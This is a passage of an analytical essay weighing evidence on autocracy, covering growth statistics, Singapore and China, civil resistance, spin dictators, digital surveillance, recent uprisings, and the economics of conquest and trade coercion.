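The estimate assumes that, apart from democracy, all countries share the same long-run growth rate. If the countries that became democracies were also better placed to use new technology, the estimate would include the extra growth in democracy's effect. Markus Eberhardt dropped this kind of assumption in a comment on the paper and found an effect about half as large. He also showed that removing a small number of observations changed the original results.

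Pesaran and Smith (2026), in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, applied the original method to 148 of the countries and obtained almost the same estimate as Acemoglu and colleagues. When they allowed countries to have different long-run growth rates, the estimated effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant. This more flexible method could miss a real effect, because half of the countries never changed regime during the period, which leaves it little data on what happens when a regime changes. Still, the 20 percent figure now looks like the high end of what the evidence supports.

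### Exaggerated growth figures

All these studies rely heavily on figures that governments report about themselves, and an autocrat can punish statisticians whose figures displease him. Stalin had the officials in charge of the 1937 Soviet census shot because he disliked its results, as the Becker Friedman Institute recounts.

In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared reported growth with satellite measurements of light at night. Places usually get brighter as their economies grow, and governments can't easily fake the light. He found that autocracies reported more growth than democracies for the same increase in brightness, and estimated that they overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent. The gap was wider where a government had more reason to exaggerate or faced fewer constraints.

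On this estimate, a government whose economy grows by 4 percent a year would report 5.4 percent. After twenty years, its reported income would be about 31 percent too high. Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy that official figures show only five democracies among the 20 fastest-growing countries between 1992 and 2013, while his adjusted figures show ten.

The method's weakness is that the link between brightness and income may differ in autocracies for reasons other than lying, such as what they produce or where they build street lights. Martinez accounted for many such differences but couldn't measure all of them. His 35 percent figure is also an average, so it doesn't show how much any particular government exaggerates.

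The most awkward recent result for critics of autocracy comes from *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (Narita, 2025), which found that democracy has reduced growth since 2000. False figures cannot explain this result, because it appears in night lights as well as official figures. To separate cause from effect, Narita used five sets of outside influences on a country's regime. Each has to affect growth only through the regime, which is hard to guarantee, though the method allows for some of them to fail this condition. The period is also short, and includes both China's boom and a financial crisis that began in rich democracies. Narita suggests that voters turned to populism and protectionism, which reduced trade and investment.

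Taken together, the studies make it more likely than not that autocracy has reduced growth on average since the Second World War, though the effect is probably modest and may have disappeared or reversed in this century. The studies provide much stronger evidence that autocracy is risky, and they offer almost no evidence that it reliably produces good rulers.

### Singapore

Singapore is the best case for the wise-ruler model. Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister from 1959 to 1990. His government let corruption investigators examine officials' bank accounts, made workers save a large part of their wages, and built the public flats in which most Singaporeans now live. It welcomed foreign manufacturers when many newly independent countries distrusted them. It also jailed opponents without trial, including Chia Thye Poh, a former member of parliament who spent more than 22 years in detention.

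Lee faced more constraints than the model requires. Singapore has almost no natural resources, and the foreign firms that employed its workers could move elsewhere if he mistreated them. He kept the legal system the British had left, and until 1994 litigants could appeal to judges in London, which helped reassure investors. This system protected businesses better than political opponents. In 1988 the London judges found that an opposition politician, J. B. Jeyaretnam, had suffered a grievous injustice, and the next year the government restricted such appeals.

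Elections also mattered, though Lee's party never came close to losing one. In 1984 his government gave the children of mothers with degrees priority in school admissions, because Lee wanted educated women to have more children. Partly because of this policy, the party's share of the vote fell by about 13 points that December, and the government dropped the policy the following year. In 2011 the party had its worst result since independence, after which it cut ministers' pay and sped up the building of flats.

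It corrected some mistakes more slowly. The government had urged couples to stop at two children and did not reverse the policy until 1987, about a decade after the birth rate fell below the level needed to replace the population.

Singapore clearly shows that an autocracy can govern a modern economy well. It is much weaker evidence that Lee Kuan Yew needed unchecked power to do so. Hong Kong grew about as fast over the same decades under British governors who did far less planning and answered to London. Both are also single cities, where a leader can find out what is happening far more easily than in a large country. Singapore also did not become more dependent on one man over time. Lee handed over to a colleague in 1990 and stayed in the cabinet until 2011. His party has since had two more prime ministers, one of them his son, and the country has kept getting richer.

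### China

China is a harder case for critics because it is so large. Jones and Olken estimate that its income per head grew 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent from his death to the end of their data. The same party, without elections or a free press, presided over both the Great Leap famine and one of the largest falls in poverty in history.

The change was largely that the leaders controlled less. In 1978 farmers in the village of Xiaogang secretly divided their collective's land among their households. Harvests rose, provincial officials protected the experiment, and within a few years the central government had allowed household farming almost everywhere. Factories still had to deliver a planned quota at a fixed price, but could sell anything extra at the market price. Deng Xiaoping, the most powerful leader after Mao, opened a few coastal zones to foreign investors and extended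 the policy when it worked. He later said that the rapid growth of rural businesses had surprised the leadership.

Hayek would have recognised most of this as using the knowledge of people on the spot. A supporter of autocracy can fairly reply that Deng needed great power to push reform past colleagues who opposed it, but his power had limits. Other veteran leaders could slow him down. Provinces competed for investment, and after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, its trading partners could challenge its policies. These limits did not protect the public from the leadership, which sent the army to shoot protesters in Beijing in 1989.

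Xi Jinping, who took over the party in 2012, has gathered much more power for himself. His supporters say that collective leadership had allowed corruption to flourish, and his government has overseen the rise of world-leading industries in electric cars and solar panels, mostly through fierce competition between firms. But businesses have also learned how exposed they are to government decisions. In November 2020, days after the billionaire Jack Ma publicly criticised financial regulators, the authorities stopped his company Ant Group from holding what would have been the largest share sale ever. In 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry.

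China's response to Covid showed both the strengths and the weaknesses of this kind of rule. Strict controls kept deaths very low for two years. By late 2022 the virus had become too infectious to contain without intolerable harm, but the government kept locking down cities while most people over 80 had not had a booster. It abandoned the policy in midwinter, within weeks of street protests in November, and many outside estimates put the resulting deaths above a million. In August 2023, after youth unemployment had reached a record 21.3 percent, the government stopped publishing the figure for several months.

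China's official growth rate has fallen from about 10 percent a year in the 2000s to about 5 percent. Personal rule can't explain the whole decline, because growth was already below 8 percent in 2012, and China also has an ageing population and too much debt tied up in housing. Catching up with richer countries gets harder, too, as there is less left to copy.

Cross-country research points the same way. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) found that autocracies grow more slowly when one person dominates them than when stronger institutions share or restrain power. The main doubt is whether personal rule causes the slower growth, since a ruler may seize more control because the economy is already in trouble. If the finding holds up, it weakens the case for the wise-ruler model in particular, because autocracies do better when the ruler has less freedom to act alone.

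### Whether complexity makes autocracy costlier

The arguments about dispersed knowledge and skilled work imply that unchecked rule should do more damage as an economy becomes more complex. Rizio and Skali describe a model by Acemoglu that makes a similar prediction for a country run by its big business owners. At first these owners are among its most productive people, so the country loses little when they use their power to keep competitors out. As new industries appear, the most talented people are increasingly outsiders, and the country falls behind a democracy where they can compete.

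Few studies test this, and their results do not agree. Acemoglu and colleagues found that democracy had similar effects at different levels of development, which counts against the prediction. Eberhardt's *Revisiting the causal effect of democracy on long-run development* suggests that the effect may depend on whether a country's income or education has passed some threshold. Jones and Olken found that leaders made a detectable difference in middle-income and rich countries but not in the poorest ones. That suggests that a ruler needs a working state to do much good or harm, but not that the harm grows faster than the good. Narita's results are the hardest to reconcile with the theory, since the world economy has never been more complex than in this century.

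Income and education are also poor measures of complexity. Kuwait is rich but sells mostly oil, while a much poorer country may have thousands of firms supplying one another. It would be better to measure the range and sophistication of what each country produces and test whether autocracies fall further behind as these increase, but none of these studies does so.

Even a well-designed test would have few cases to work with, because hardly any autocracies have a rich, complex economy that doesn't depend on oil. Singapore is the clearest exception. South Korea and Taiwan grew quickly under dictators but became democracies before they were fully rich. Such cases may be rare because autocrats can't run these economies, or because educated people demand democracy and often get it. China's income per head is about a third of America's after adjusting for prices. If it gets most of the way to the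 American level while one man holds this much power, that will be strong evidence against the theory that autocrats can't run rich, complex economies.

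## Evidence on repression and resistance within states

An autocrat can survive a weak economy if he can stop people from removing him. If coercion has become less effective, uprisings should succeed more often and rulers should find open violence less useful. Both predictions fitted the evidence fairly well until about 2010 but have fitted it badly since.

### How often uprisings succeed

Sharp argued mostly from examples that rulers fall when people stop cooperating. In their 2008 article *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth instead counted the outcomes of 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to bring down a government, expel an occupier or secede. They classed a campaign as nonviolent if it relied mainly on methods such as strikes, boycotts and marches. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and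 had a discernible effect on the outcome, and as a limited success if it won only significant concessions, such as limited autonomy. By this measure, 53 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of violent ones.

Their explanation is that far more people will join a boycott than a guerrilla band, and that a government loses support when it shoots unarmed people. When governments responded with violence, large-scale defections by soldiers or police more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success. But nonviolent campaigns were not significantly more likely than violent ones to cause such defections. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that officials and other civilians may have changed sides instead, as in many of the revolutions of 1989.

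*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) extended the count to 2019 and found almost the same success rates, 51 percent for nonviolent campaigns and 26 percent for violent ones, among 565 campaigns that had ended. A campaign counts as a success if it overthrows a government or wins independence within a year of its peak, so it can succeed without ending dictatorship. Sudanese protesters brought down Omar al-Bashir in April 2019, but generals seized full power in 2021 and went to war with each other in 2023.

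### Missing failures

A strike that the police break up within a week may leave no historical record, unlike protests that topple a government. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledged that their list could not include nonviolent campaigns that governments crushed early. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak, 2023) describes a search by the political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq, who found 13 missing campaigns in South America. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded.

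Small violent failures are missing too. Most of the violent campaigns come from a database of conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths, so a rebel band that the army wiped out in its first month would not appear. Reversing the basic comparison would also require many missing nonviolent failures. On the original list, 53 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded. Lowering that rate to the violent campaigns' 26 percent would take about 104 unrecorded failures for every 100 nonviolent campaigns listed.

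Nonviolent campaigns may also do better because they arise where success is easier, such as under more tolerant governments. Chenoweth and Stephan (2011), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, the book that grew out of the article, used regressions to account for such differences. Dworschak reran them and found that adding a single failed nonviolent campaign would, on average, overturn the main result. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, found that the book had misreported some results, making them look more favourable to nonviolence. They concluded that the evidence doesn't clearly support a large nonviolent advantage, but doesn't suggest that nonviolence backfires either.

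Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026. In a working paper from that August, listed on Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page, they call the evidence for nonviolent resistance "surprisingly strong".

This dispute is mostly about whether protesters should avoid violence. Even the original figures are fairly encouraging for rulers who rely on force. Governments denied full success to almost half of the nonviolent campaigns and about three-quarters of the violent ones, and counting any failed campaigns missing from the data would make governments' record look better.

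### Why uprisings fail more often now

According to Chenoweth, success rates for nonviolent campaigns stayed above 40 percent from the 1960s until about 2010. They have since fallen below 34 percent, although protesters launched 96 such campaigns between 2010 and 2019, far more than in any earlier decade.

| Nonviolent campaigns | 1990s | 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 65 percent | Under 34 percent |
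| Average share of the population taking part at the peak | 2.7 percent | 1.3 percent |
| Share with a violent fringe | 30 to 35 percent | More than half |

Chenoweth considers several explanations that involve governments: the surviving autocracies may be unusually tough, the United States has lost interest in promoting democracy, and rulers have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence. But Chenoweth puts most of the blame on the movements, which have become smaller and rely on marches when a general strike would do more damage. Movements can use social media to fill a square within days, but the crowd may have no organisation that can negotiate or keep going for months.

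These explanations are hard to separate, because if the police read activists' messages, arrest organisers early and plant provocateurs, movements will become smaller, less organised and more violent. Armed rebellions have also done worse, with only 8 percent succeeding since 2010, and a reliance on street marches can't explain their decline. Rebels lost much of their foreign funding when the Cold War ended, which probably accounts for some of it. Still, since protest movements and armed rebellions both fail more often, governments have probably got better at defeating them.

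Part of the fall may come from better reporting. A failed protest in a provincial city now appears online within minutes, but researchers may never have heard of a similar one in 1992. If they missed 91 failures for every 100 campaigns they recorded in the 1990s, the true success rate then was also about 34 percent. That is a lot of missing campaigns, but even a smaller number would mean the success rate fell less than recorded.

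The growing number of attempts could also lower the success rate without any government becoming stronger. Suppose that 50 well-prepared movements challenge their governments in one decade and 25 of them win. If 50 equally well-prepared movements try in the next decade and 25 win again, but 40 hasty movements also try and only five win, the overall rate drops from 50 to 33 percent.

The failure rate is higher when success is measured more strictly, presumably because removing a president is much easier than establishing a democracy. The Ash Center's Nonviolent Action Lab at Harvard puts the failure rate of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 at about 90 percent.

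### From terror to spin

A ruler can prevent an uprising by persuading people not to start one. In *Spin Dictators* (2022), the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman argue that many autocrats have moved from open terror to managing information. A "fear dictator" such as Stalin openly kills and jails people to frighten everyone else. A "spin dictator" pretends to be a democrat. He holds elections, tolerates a few critical newspapers, and uses friendly television stations to convince the public that he is competent. He prefers to silence critics by suing them for libel or charging them with tax offences rather than by executing them. Guriev and Treisman treat Lee Kuan Yew as a pioneer of this style.

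Guriev and Treisman sorted autocrats who had held power for at least five years by how they ruled. Roughly, a spin dictator had to allow some opposition parties and critical media, and have fewer than ten political killings a year and fewer than 1,000 political prisoners. Fear dictators fell from 60 percent of autocrats who took power in the 1970s to fewer than 10 percent of those who took power in the 2000s, while spin dictators rose from 13 to 53 percent. The rest were mixtures of the two. Guriev and Treisman also compared speeches and found that the newer autocrats talk about the economy and public services, much as elected politicians do, while the older ones talked far more about violence.

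Their explanation is close to the argument about skilled work. As economies come to depend on educated people and foreign investors, terror does them more damage, and foreign reporters and human rights groups make it harder to hide. But the end of the Cold War probably helped too, because less foreign money went to armed rebels and rulers had fewer guerrillas to kill.

Some autocrats may simply be popular. Coleman (2012), in *Popular Despotism*, argues that people will support a ruling party without mass coercion as long as they share a sweeping national project that they think serves their interests. He expects this support to fade with time.

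### Weaker or cheaper

A fall in political killings could mean that violence has become too damaging to rulers, or that they can get the same obedience with less of it. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) describe manipulating information as a less demanding alternative to outright repression, which fits the second interpretation. So does Dari-Mattiacci's point that threats take few resources when disobedience is easy to see.

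Suppose an activist would organise a banned party as long as her expected prison time was no more than six months. If the police catch one organiser in fifty, they need a sentence of more than 25 years to deter her, but if they catch half, anything over a year is enough. If the threat deters everybody, nobody goes to prison. Guriev and Treisman's measures would record a ruler who hardly used force, although his opponents had given up because he threatened it.

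Even if many of these rulers really are popular, as the list experiment suggested Putin was in 2015, they can still use fear. Putin's later conduct suggests that he kept it in reserve. After invading Ukraine in 2022, his government shut down most of the remaining independent media and introduced prison sentences of up to 15 years for spreading "false information" about the army. Russia was by then much more educated and connected than the Soviet Union had been, but this did not stop him from returning to rule by fear.

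Chenoweth's research, summarised in Peace Science Digest, shows a similar mixture. Governments used lethal violence against 92 percent of nonviolent campaigns after 2007, up from 80 percent between 1900 and 2006, but mass killings of nonviolent protesters became less common. The decline in mass killings might mean that rulers fear the consequences of a massacre or that they no longer need one.

The newest figures on regimes suggest that the move away from open repression has stalled. Nord and colleagues count 35 closed autocracies in 2025, up from 22 in 2019. These countries have 28 percent of the world's people, slightly more than all the democracies put together. Torture has become substantially more common in 33 countries over the past decade. (The total of 92 autocracies is less exact than it looks. Some countries are so close to the dividing line that the true number could be anywhere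 from 84 to 105.)

More autocracy does not always mean more violence. Many recent autocrats won an election and then weakened the courts and the press. According to Re: Russia, Staffan Lindberg, the political scientist who founded the V-Dem Institute, thinks countries now become autocratic much more slowly than in the twentieth century, and typically with less violence.

### Digital surveillance

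If coercion has become easier, better surveillance should help rulers. The best evidence on this comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched records of local governments' purchases of facial recognition with news reports of unrest. Police forces bought more of the technology after unrest in their area, and the purchases reduced later unrest.

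Places that buy cameras may also be hiring more police or giving people what they want, so a simple comparison could mislead. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, because people protest more when conditions are good for being outdoors. They found that such weather produced less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition. They also found that the companies with police contracts went on to develop more software, for commercial customers as well as for the government. In this industry, government spending on repression funded some innovation, although the argument about skilled work might lead one to expect repression to hold innovation back.

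Their measure of unrest depends on news reports, and a government that watches people more closely may also censor more. The cameras did not prevent the protests against Covid controls in November 2022, which spread to many cities within days. But the police could trace participants afterwards, partly through their phones, and the protests soon stopped.

The political scientist Xu Xu studied what surveillance does to everybody else. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) starts from the dictator's dilemma. A ruler who can't tell which of his subjects are dangerous has to keep everyone reasonably content. Suppose that ten people in a town of 1,000 would organise a revolt:

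| | Ruler can't identify them | Ruler can identify them |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits for all 1,000 people, at 1 each | 1,000 | 0 |
| Surveillance | 0 | 300 |
| Jailing ten people, at 20 each | 0 | 200 |
| Total cost | 1,000 | 500 |

Once the ruler can find the ten, he halves his costs by jailing them, and the other 990 lose their benefits although they never threatened him. Xu tested this by comparing Chinese counties that received a digital surveillance system at different times. After getting the system, county governments spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. The comparison assumes that the counties would otherwise have followed similar paths, which nobody can fully check. If it holds, surveillance solves part of the dictator's dilemma but leaves most people worse off.

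Democracies use similar tools. Sania and colleagues compared six AI systems: number-plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain, a Dutch tool for checking welfare claims, the Israeli army's Lavender system for identifying targets, a Chinese policing platform used in Xinjiang, and Sfera, which recognises faces in the Moscow metro. They found that many of the features that make such systems dangerous were present in both democracies and autocracies, although they had expected sharp differences. These features included the use of administrative data for policing, rules too weak to deter misuse, and staff who did not carry out the human checks meant to restrain the system.

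The study covers only systems with enough public evidence in English, so its six cases can't show how common these problems are. It also didn't measure whether people became more obedient. Its most useful finding is that when many agencies and companies each run a small part of a system, nobody is clearly responsible for the whole, so decentralising the technology may not protect people from it.

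### Bangladesh and Tanzania

Two recent uprisings show how much can depend on the security forces. Both began under governments that held elections but did not allow a fair contest.

In July 2024 students in Bangladesh protested against a rule that reserved 30 percent of government jobs for the descendants of veterans of the 1971 independence war. The prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, responded with police, a curfew and an internet shutdown, and her party's supporters attacked the students. UN investigators later estimated that as many as 1,400 people were killed, most of them shot by security forces. The killings turned a dispute about jobs into a demand for her resignation. In early August army commanders decided that their soldiers would not fire on the crowds, and on 5 August Hasina fled to India.

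Tanzanians protested on 29 October 2025, the day of an election in which President Samia Suluhu Hassan had no serious opponent. The best-known opposition leader, Tundu Lissu, was in prison on a treason charge, and the authorities had disqualified another challenger. The government cut off the internet, imposed a curfew and sent soldiers to support the police. The UN human rights office said hundreds of people appeared to have died. Officials declared Hassan the winner with about 98 percent of the vote, and she took the oath of office within a week. When activists called for new protests on 9 December, police and soldiers filled the streets and hardly anyone protested.

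Peaceful discipline doesn't explain the difference, since crowds attacked police stations in both countries. The Bangladeshi students had about five weeks to build support, and they began with a demand that people could back without wanting a revolution. The Tanzanians challenged the president directly, with their leaders in prison, and lost the internet within hours. The most important difference was probably that Bangladesh's generals abandoned their leader and Tanzania's did not. (A government with automated soldiers would not have to worry about this.)

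Foreign ties may have influenced the generals in Bangladesh. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, said his office had warned the army that if it joined the crackdown, it could lose its role in UN peacekeeping, which brings it money and prestige. The army said it knew of no such warning. Tanzania also supplies UN peacekeepers, but its army still helped the police, so such ties do not reliably restrain a government.

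Even in Bangladesh, removing the ruler did not immediately bring democracy. Nord and colleagues class it as a closed autocracy in 2025, when it had an unelected interim government. Voters did not choose a new parliament until February 2026. Chenoweth and Cebul (2026), in *Why Gen-Z Is Rising*, found that youth movements like Bangladesh's rarely fix the underlying grievances quickly. Having no leaders helps these movements spread, but leaves nobody to bargain with the people who take over. In Madagascar, where young protesters helped to bring down the president in October 2025, an army colonel replaced him.

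Nepal's government fell in September 2025 within two days of the police shooting protesters. The protesters used the chat platform Discord to choose an interim prime minister, according to Nonviolence International's *From Social Media to the Frontline*. But Nord and colleagues class Nepal as a democracy, so its case is weaker evidence of how autocrats survive. Iran is a better test, because its security forces put down nationwide protests in January 2026. The government itself counted more than 3,000 dead.

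### Whether force has become less effective

Since 2010, uprisings have become more common and a smaller share of them have succeeded. Repression has evidently not stopped people from rebelling, but it has defeated them more often. Success rates alone can mislead because they cover only the uprisings that happen. If cameras deterred every weak movement, the few that remained would be strong and would win more often, even though repression was working better than before.

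The best evidence that coercion was becoming less effective comes from the 1980s to the 2000s, when communist governments fell and new autocrats killed fewer of their opponents. Much of this happened around the collapse of the Soviet Union, which had kept several of those governments in power, so it may have been a single shock rather than a lasting trend. Since 2010, work has become more skilled and people have become far better connected. If these changes were steadily weakening rulers' ability to hold power by force, uprisings should have become more successful.

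The past fifteen years therefore provide evidence against the claim that coercion has become less effective, at least when rulers use it to stay in power. There is much less evidence from this period about whether threats make people work well.

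## Evidence on conquest and economic pressure between states

A ruler who can control his own people by force may find force less useful against foreigners. A government that invades or bullies its trading partners risks losing goods, loans and customers that it can't easily replace, and some writers have expected this risk to restrain powerful states. Others reply that a state can threaten to withhold those goods and loans, so interdependence may give it a way to coerce others.

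### Norman Angell on conquest

In *The Great Illusion*, the journalist Norman Angell (1910) disputed an assumption held by many people in Britain and Germany before the First World War, that a victorious Germany could take over British trade and grow rich from it. He argued that modern wealth depends on credit and contracts, which an invader cannot seize without damaging them. If Germany confiscated British shares, ships and mines, British credit would collapse and damage German finance, so Germany would lose more than it had taken. Germany could avoid this by leaving private property alone, but then the owners would keep it.

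Angell's main example was Alsace. Germany annexed it in 1871, but no individual German acquired Alsatian property as spoils. He also noted that some small states could borrow more cheaply than great powers. Belgian 3 percent bonds sold for 96 and German 3 percent bonds for 82, which implies yields of about 3.1 and 3.7 percent.

Angell wrote that his argument was "not that war is impossible, but that it is futile". He expected governments to keep arming for as long as they believed conquest was profitable, so the outbreak of war in 1914 does not refute him. Many people misremember him as having called war impossible four years before it broke out, a criticism that Wyne (2014), in *Disillusioned by the Great Illusion*, describes as standard.

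A better objection is that Angell mostly asked whether the conqueror's citizens would gain. Annexing Alsace and part of Lorraine gave the German government more taxpayers and conscripts, as well as large iron ore deposits. A ruler who lives on taxes, like Olson's stationary bandit, may want more subjects even if conquering them makes none of his existing subjects richer.

### What Germany took from occupied Europe

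In 1940 Germany began exacting tribute from France, which Angell also thought had become economically impossible to do to a conquered people. France had to pay 400 million francs a day, supposedly towards the cost of its own occupation but far more than the occupation cost. The Banque de France credited francs to a German account, and German agencies spent them on French goods. An exchange rate that greatly overvalued the German currency made those goods cheap. French factories got paid, so they had a reason to keep producing, while the French public bore the cost through taxes, government borrowing and inflation.

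Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, give the payments as a share of French output:

| Year | Payments as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 1940 (part of the year) | 19.5 percent |
| 1941 | 36.8 percent |
| 1942 | 36.9 percent |
| 1943 | 55.5 percent |
| 1944 (part of the year) | 27.9 percent |

The true shares were somewhat lower, because the GDP figures miss much of a large black market. But Occhino and colleagues estimate that the payments required a 16 percent cut in French consumption for twenty years.

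Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) compared the German occupations in both world wars with the French occupation of the Ruhr, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He concluded that a ruthless occupier can profit from an industrial society. People in such a society depend on wages and rations, so an occupier can force them to work by threatening them with starvation, and good roads and telephones help the occupier's police as well as its opponents. Where occupiers profited little, as in Belgium in the First World War, Liberman blamed their lack of ruthlessness. He estimated, conservatively in his view, that a conquered industrial country is worth half as much to the conqueror's economy as a committed ally.

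The totals for the Second World War broadly support him. Klemann (2020), in *Exploitation and destruction in Nazi-occupied Europe*, estimates that occupied countries met 28.6 percent of Germany's war costs, counting booty and forced labour. Scherner and White (2016), in *Paying for Hitler's War*, put the share at between a quarter and a third. They report that France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, but Denmark only about a tenth.

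Klemann calculates that the occupied western countries alone would have supplied about 40 percent of Germany's needs if Germany had exploited them as heavily as its own economy. It took less, which he blames mainly on a shortage of coal and raw materials, which German leaders preferred to keep at home, rather than on sabotage. From 1942 the Germans rounded up young western Europeans to work in Germany, but for every one they caught, two went into hiding. Germany did better when it left workers in their own factories, as one would expect given the cost of supervising unwilling workers.

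The poorer east yielded only 90 Reichsmarks per head, compared with 1,170 in the west, although these figures exclude booty and forced labour, which fell heavily on easterners. According to the historian Kim Christian Priemel, racist repression and mass murder in occupied Ukraine were a means of exploitation but also hindered it. He also thinks that the German war machine would probably have ground to a halt well before 1945 without Ukrainian raw materials. This suggests that even a very wasteful occupier can obtain ore and grain.

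Liberman left out the cost of fighting the war and of retaliation by other countries, and he accepts that conquest usually loses money once these are included. He therefore disagrees with Angell less than he seems to. But if he is right, armies and alliances do more to protect rich countries from conquest than economic complexity does.

### Production spread across borders

Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, objected that Liberman had studied only countries that were successfully conquered. A population that resists an invasion fiercely will probably resist an occupation too, so Britain, if conquered, might have been much less profitable to Germany than France was. Liberman's only case from after 1945, the Soviet empire, is his weakest. One study that Brooks cites estimated that the empire cost up to 3 percent of Soviet output in 1980,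 with nearly two-thirds of that going to Eastern Europe. According to a 1988 report to the Soviet premier, subsidies to the region were costing $17 billion a year.

Brooks thought that changes in production had made advanced countries less rewarding to conquer, even if nobody resists. When firms make one product in several countries, an invader who takes one country gets only part of the supply chain. Firms also depend more on alliances with foreign partners, who might leave after a conquest, and on foreign investors, who can build their next factory elsewhere. The most advanced economies rely on new ideas, and on investors willing to risk money on them. Those investors have little reason to trust a home-grown autocrat's promise not to confiscate the results, and even less reason to trust an invader's.

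Brooks's figures show how much production had changed. Western Europe held 8 percent of the world's foreign direct investment (businesses that foreigners own or control) in 1914 and 43 percent in 1993. By 1992, multinational companies' international production generated about $7 trillion in sales, compared with $3 trillion for trade between unrelated firms. They don't measure how much a conqueror would lose, since nobody has conquered such an economy and tried to run it. Brooks described his arguments as deductive, said that none was decisive alone, and limited them to the most advanced countries.

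Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced computer chips, would be the obvious test of whether conquest still works. Even if China captured the factories intact, it would still need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and American software to run them. But China's rivals would lose their chips too, and a ruler who cares mainly about being stronger than his rivals might accept the loss.

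### Markets and peace

A related argument holds that capitalism makes countries less likely to fight. In *The Capitalist Peace*, Gartzke (2007) compared pairs of countries year by year, counting their wars and lesser military disputes. He found that economic development, free markets and similar foreign-policy interests were associated with fewer disputes. Once he accounted for these, democracy no longer seemed to make a difference.

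Part of his explanation is that rich countries gain less from land and minerals and find occupation expensive because it takes a lot of labour. Financial markets may also help governments judge each other's threats. If a president's talk of war drives investors away and he keeps threatening it, his opponent learns that he is serious and can make a deal before fighting starts.

In *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, Dafoe (2011) found that Gartzke's result depended on leaving out observations from before 1966 and from certain communist countries, and on how Gartzke controlled for region and time. According to *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, the 1980s were the only time when financial openness was tied closely enough to democracy and peace to explain away the link between them. The political scientist Gerald Schneider complains that this research does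 not clearly explain how dealings between businesses and politicians would make governments more peaceful.

Most of this debate is over whether markets or democracy explains peace between states. Gartzke's evidence concerns military disputes, so even if he is right, two countries that trade heavily could still stay far from war while one uses the trade to coerce the other.

### Trade as a source of power

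In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways that trade can increase a country's power. It provides goods that the country can use in war (the supply effect), and it gives the country power over any partner that would find the trade hard to replace (the influence effect). The more a partner gains from trade, the more it loses if the trade stops, so a government seeking power may offer generous terms.

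In the 1930s Nazi Germany bought crops from south-eastern Europe, often above the world price, and paid in marks that the sellers could spend only on German goods. By 1938 Germany took 59 percent of Bulgaria's exports and supplied 52 percent of its imports, while Bulgaria accounted for little more than 1 percent of Germany's trade. If the trade had stopped, Germany would hardly have been affected, but Bulgaria would have lost more than half its foreign market. Bulgarians who sold to Germany also had a reason to press their own government to stay friendly.

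Bulgaria joined Germany's side in 1941, but by then German troops were at its border, so trade alone doesn't explain the decision. Even after joining, Bulgaria refused to declare war on the Soviet Union. Some of Germany's partners also benefited from the trade for a time. Occhino and colleagues note that Hungary used its agreement with Germany to revive a depressed economy.

### Control of a hub

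Hirschman focused mainly on trade between pairs of countries. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued that a state can gain even more power by controlling a hub, a point in a network that most of the traffic must pass through.

Their best example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks but does not hold the money. Linking 11,000 banks directly to one another would take about 60 million links, while linking each bank to one hub takes 11,000. Each new member also makes the hub more useful to the next, so banks have little reason to join a smaller rival. The hub could therefore become a tool of coercion without anyone having planned it.

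A hub is a good place to spy on the messages that pass through it. Each SWIFT payment instruction includes a sender, a recipient and an amount, and SWIFT kept copies at a data centre in Virginia, where American law applied. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury ordered SWIFT to hand over records and used them to trace terrorist funding. The public found out only in 2006. Farrell and Newman call this use of a hub the panopticon effect, after a prison design that lets one guard watch every cell.

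Whoever has authority over a network's hub can also shut others out, which is known as the chokepoint effect. In 2012 members of the US Congress pushed for penalties against SWIFT if it kept serving sanctioned Iranian banks, and the European Union then ordered it to cut them off. The banks could still try to arrange payments by other means, but few foreign banks would take the trouble or risk American penalties. Iran's oil exports fell by about half, though a European oil embargo and American pressure on buyers caused much of the fall.

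To spy on other states through a network hub or exclude them from it, a state needs legal authority over the hub and officials who know how to use it. Exclusion undermines spying, because the US Treasury learns nothing from payments that no longer go through SWIFT. Russia began building its own messaging system after Western governments threatened to cut it off from SWIFT in 2014, and China launched its own payments system in 2015.

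Sanctions can hurt a country without making it obey. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), judged about a third of 204 sanctions episodes at least partly successful. Robert Pape had re-examined 40 successes from an earlier edition and rejected all but five, mostly because he found that force or some other cause better explained the outcome. Both counts may miss threats that worked before sanctions were imposed, so economic pressure could be more effective than they suggest.

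### Russia's war on Ukraine

In 2021 Russia supplied about 45 percent of the EU's gas imports. German governments had long hoped that such trade would restrain Russia, but Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central-bank reserves and cut several large Russian banks off from SWIFT. At first they spared Gazprombank, which handled payments for Russian gas, because Europe still needed the gas.

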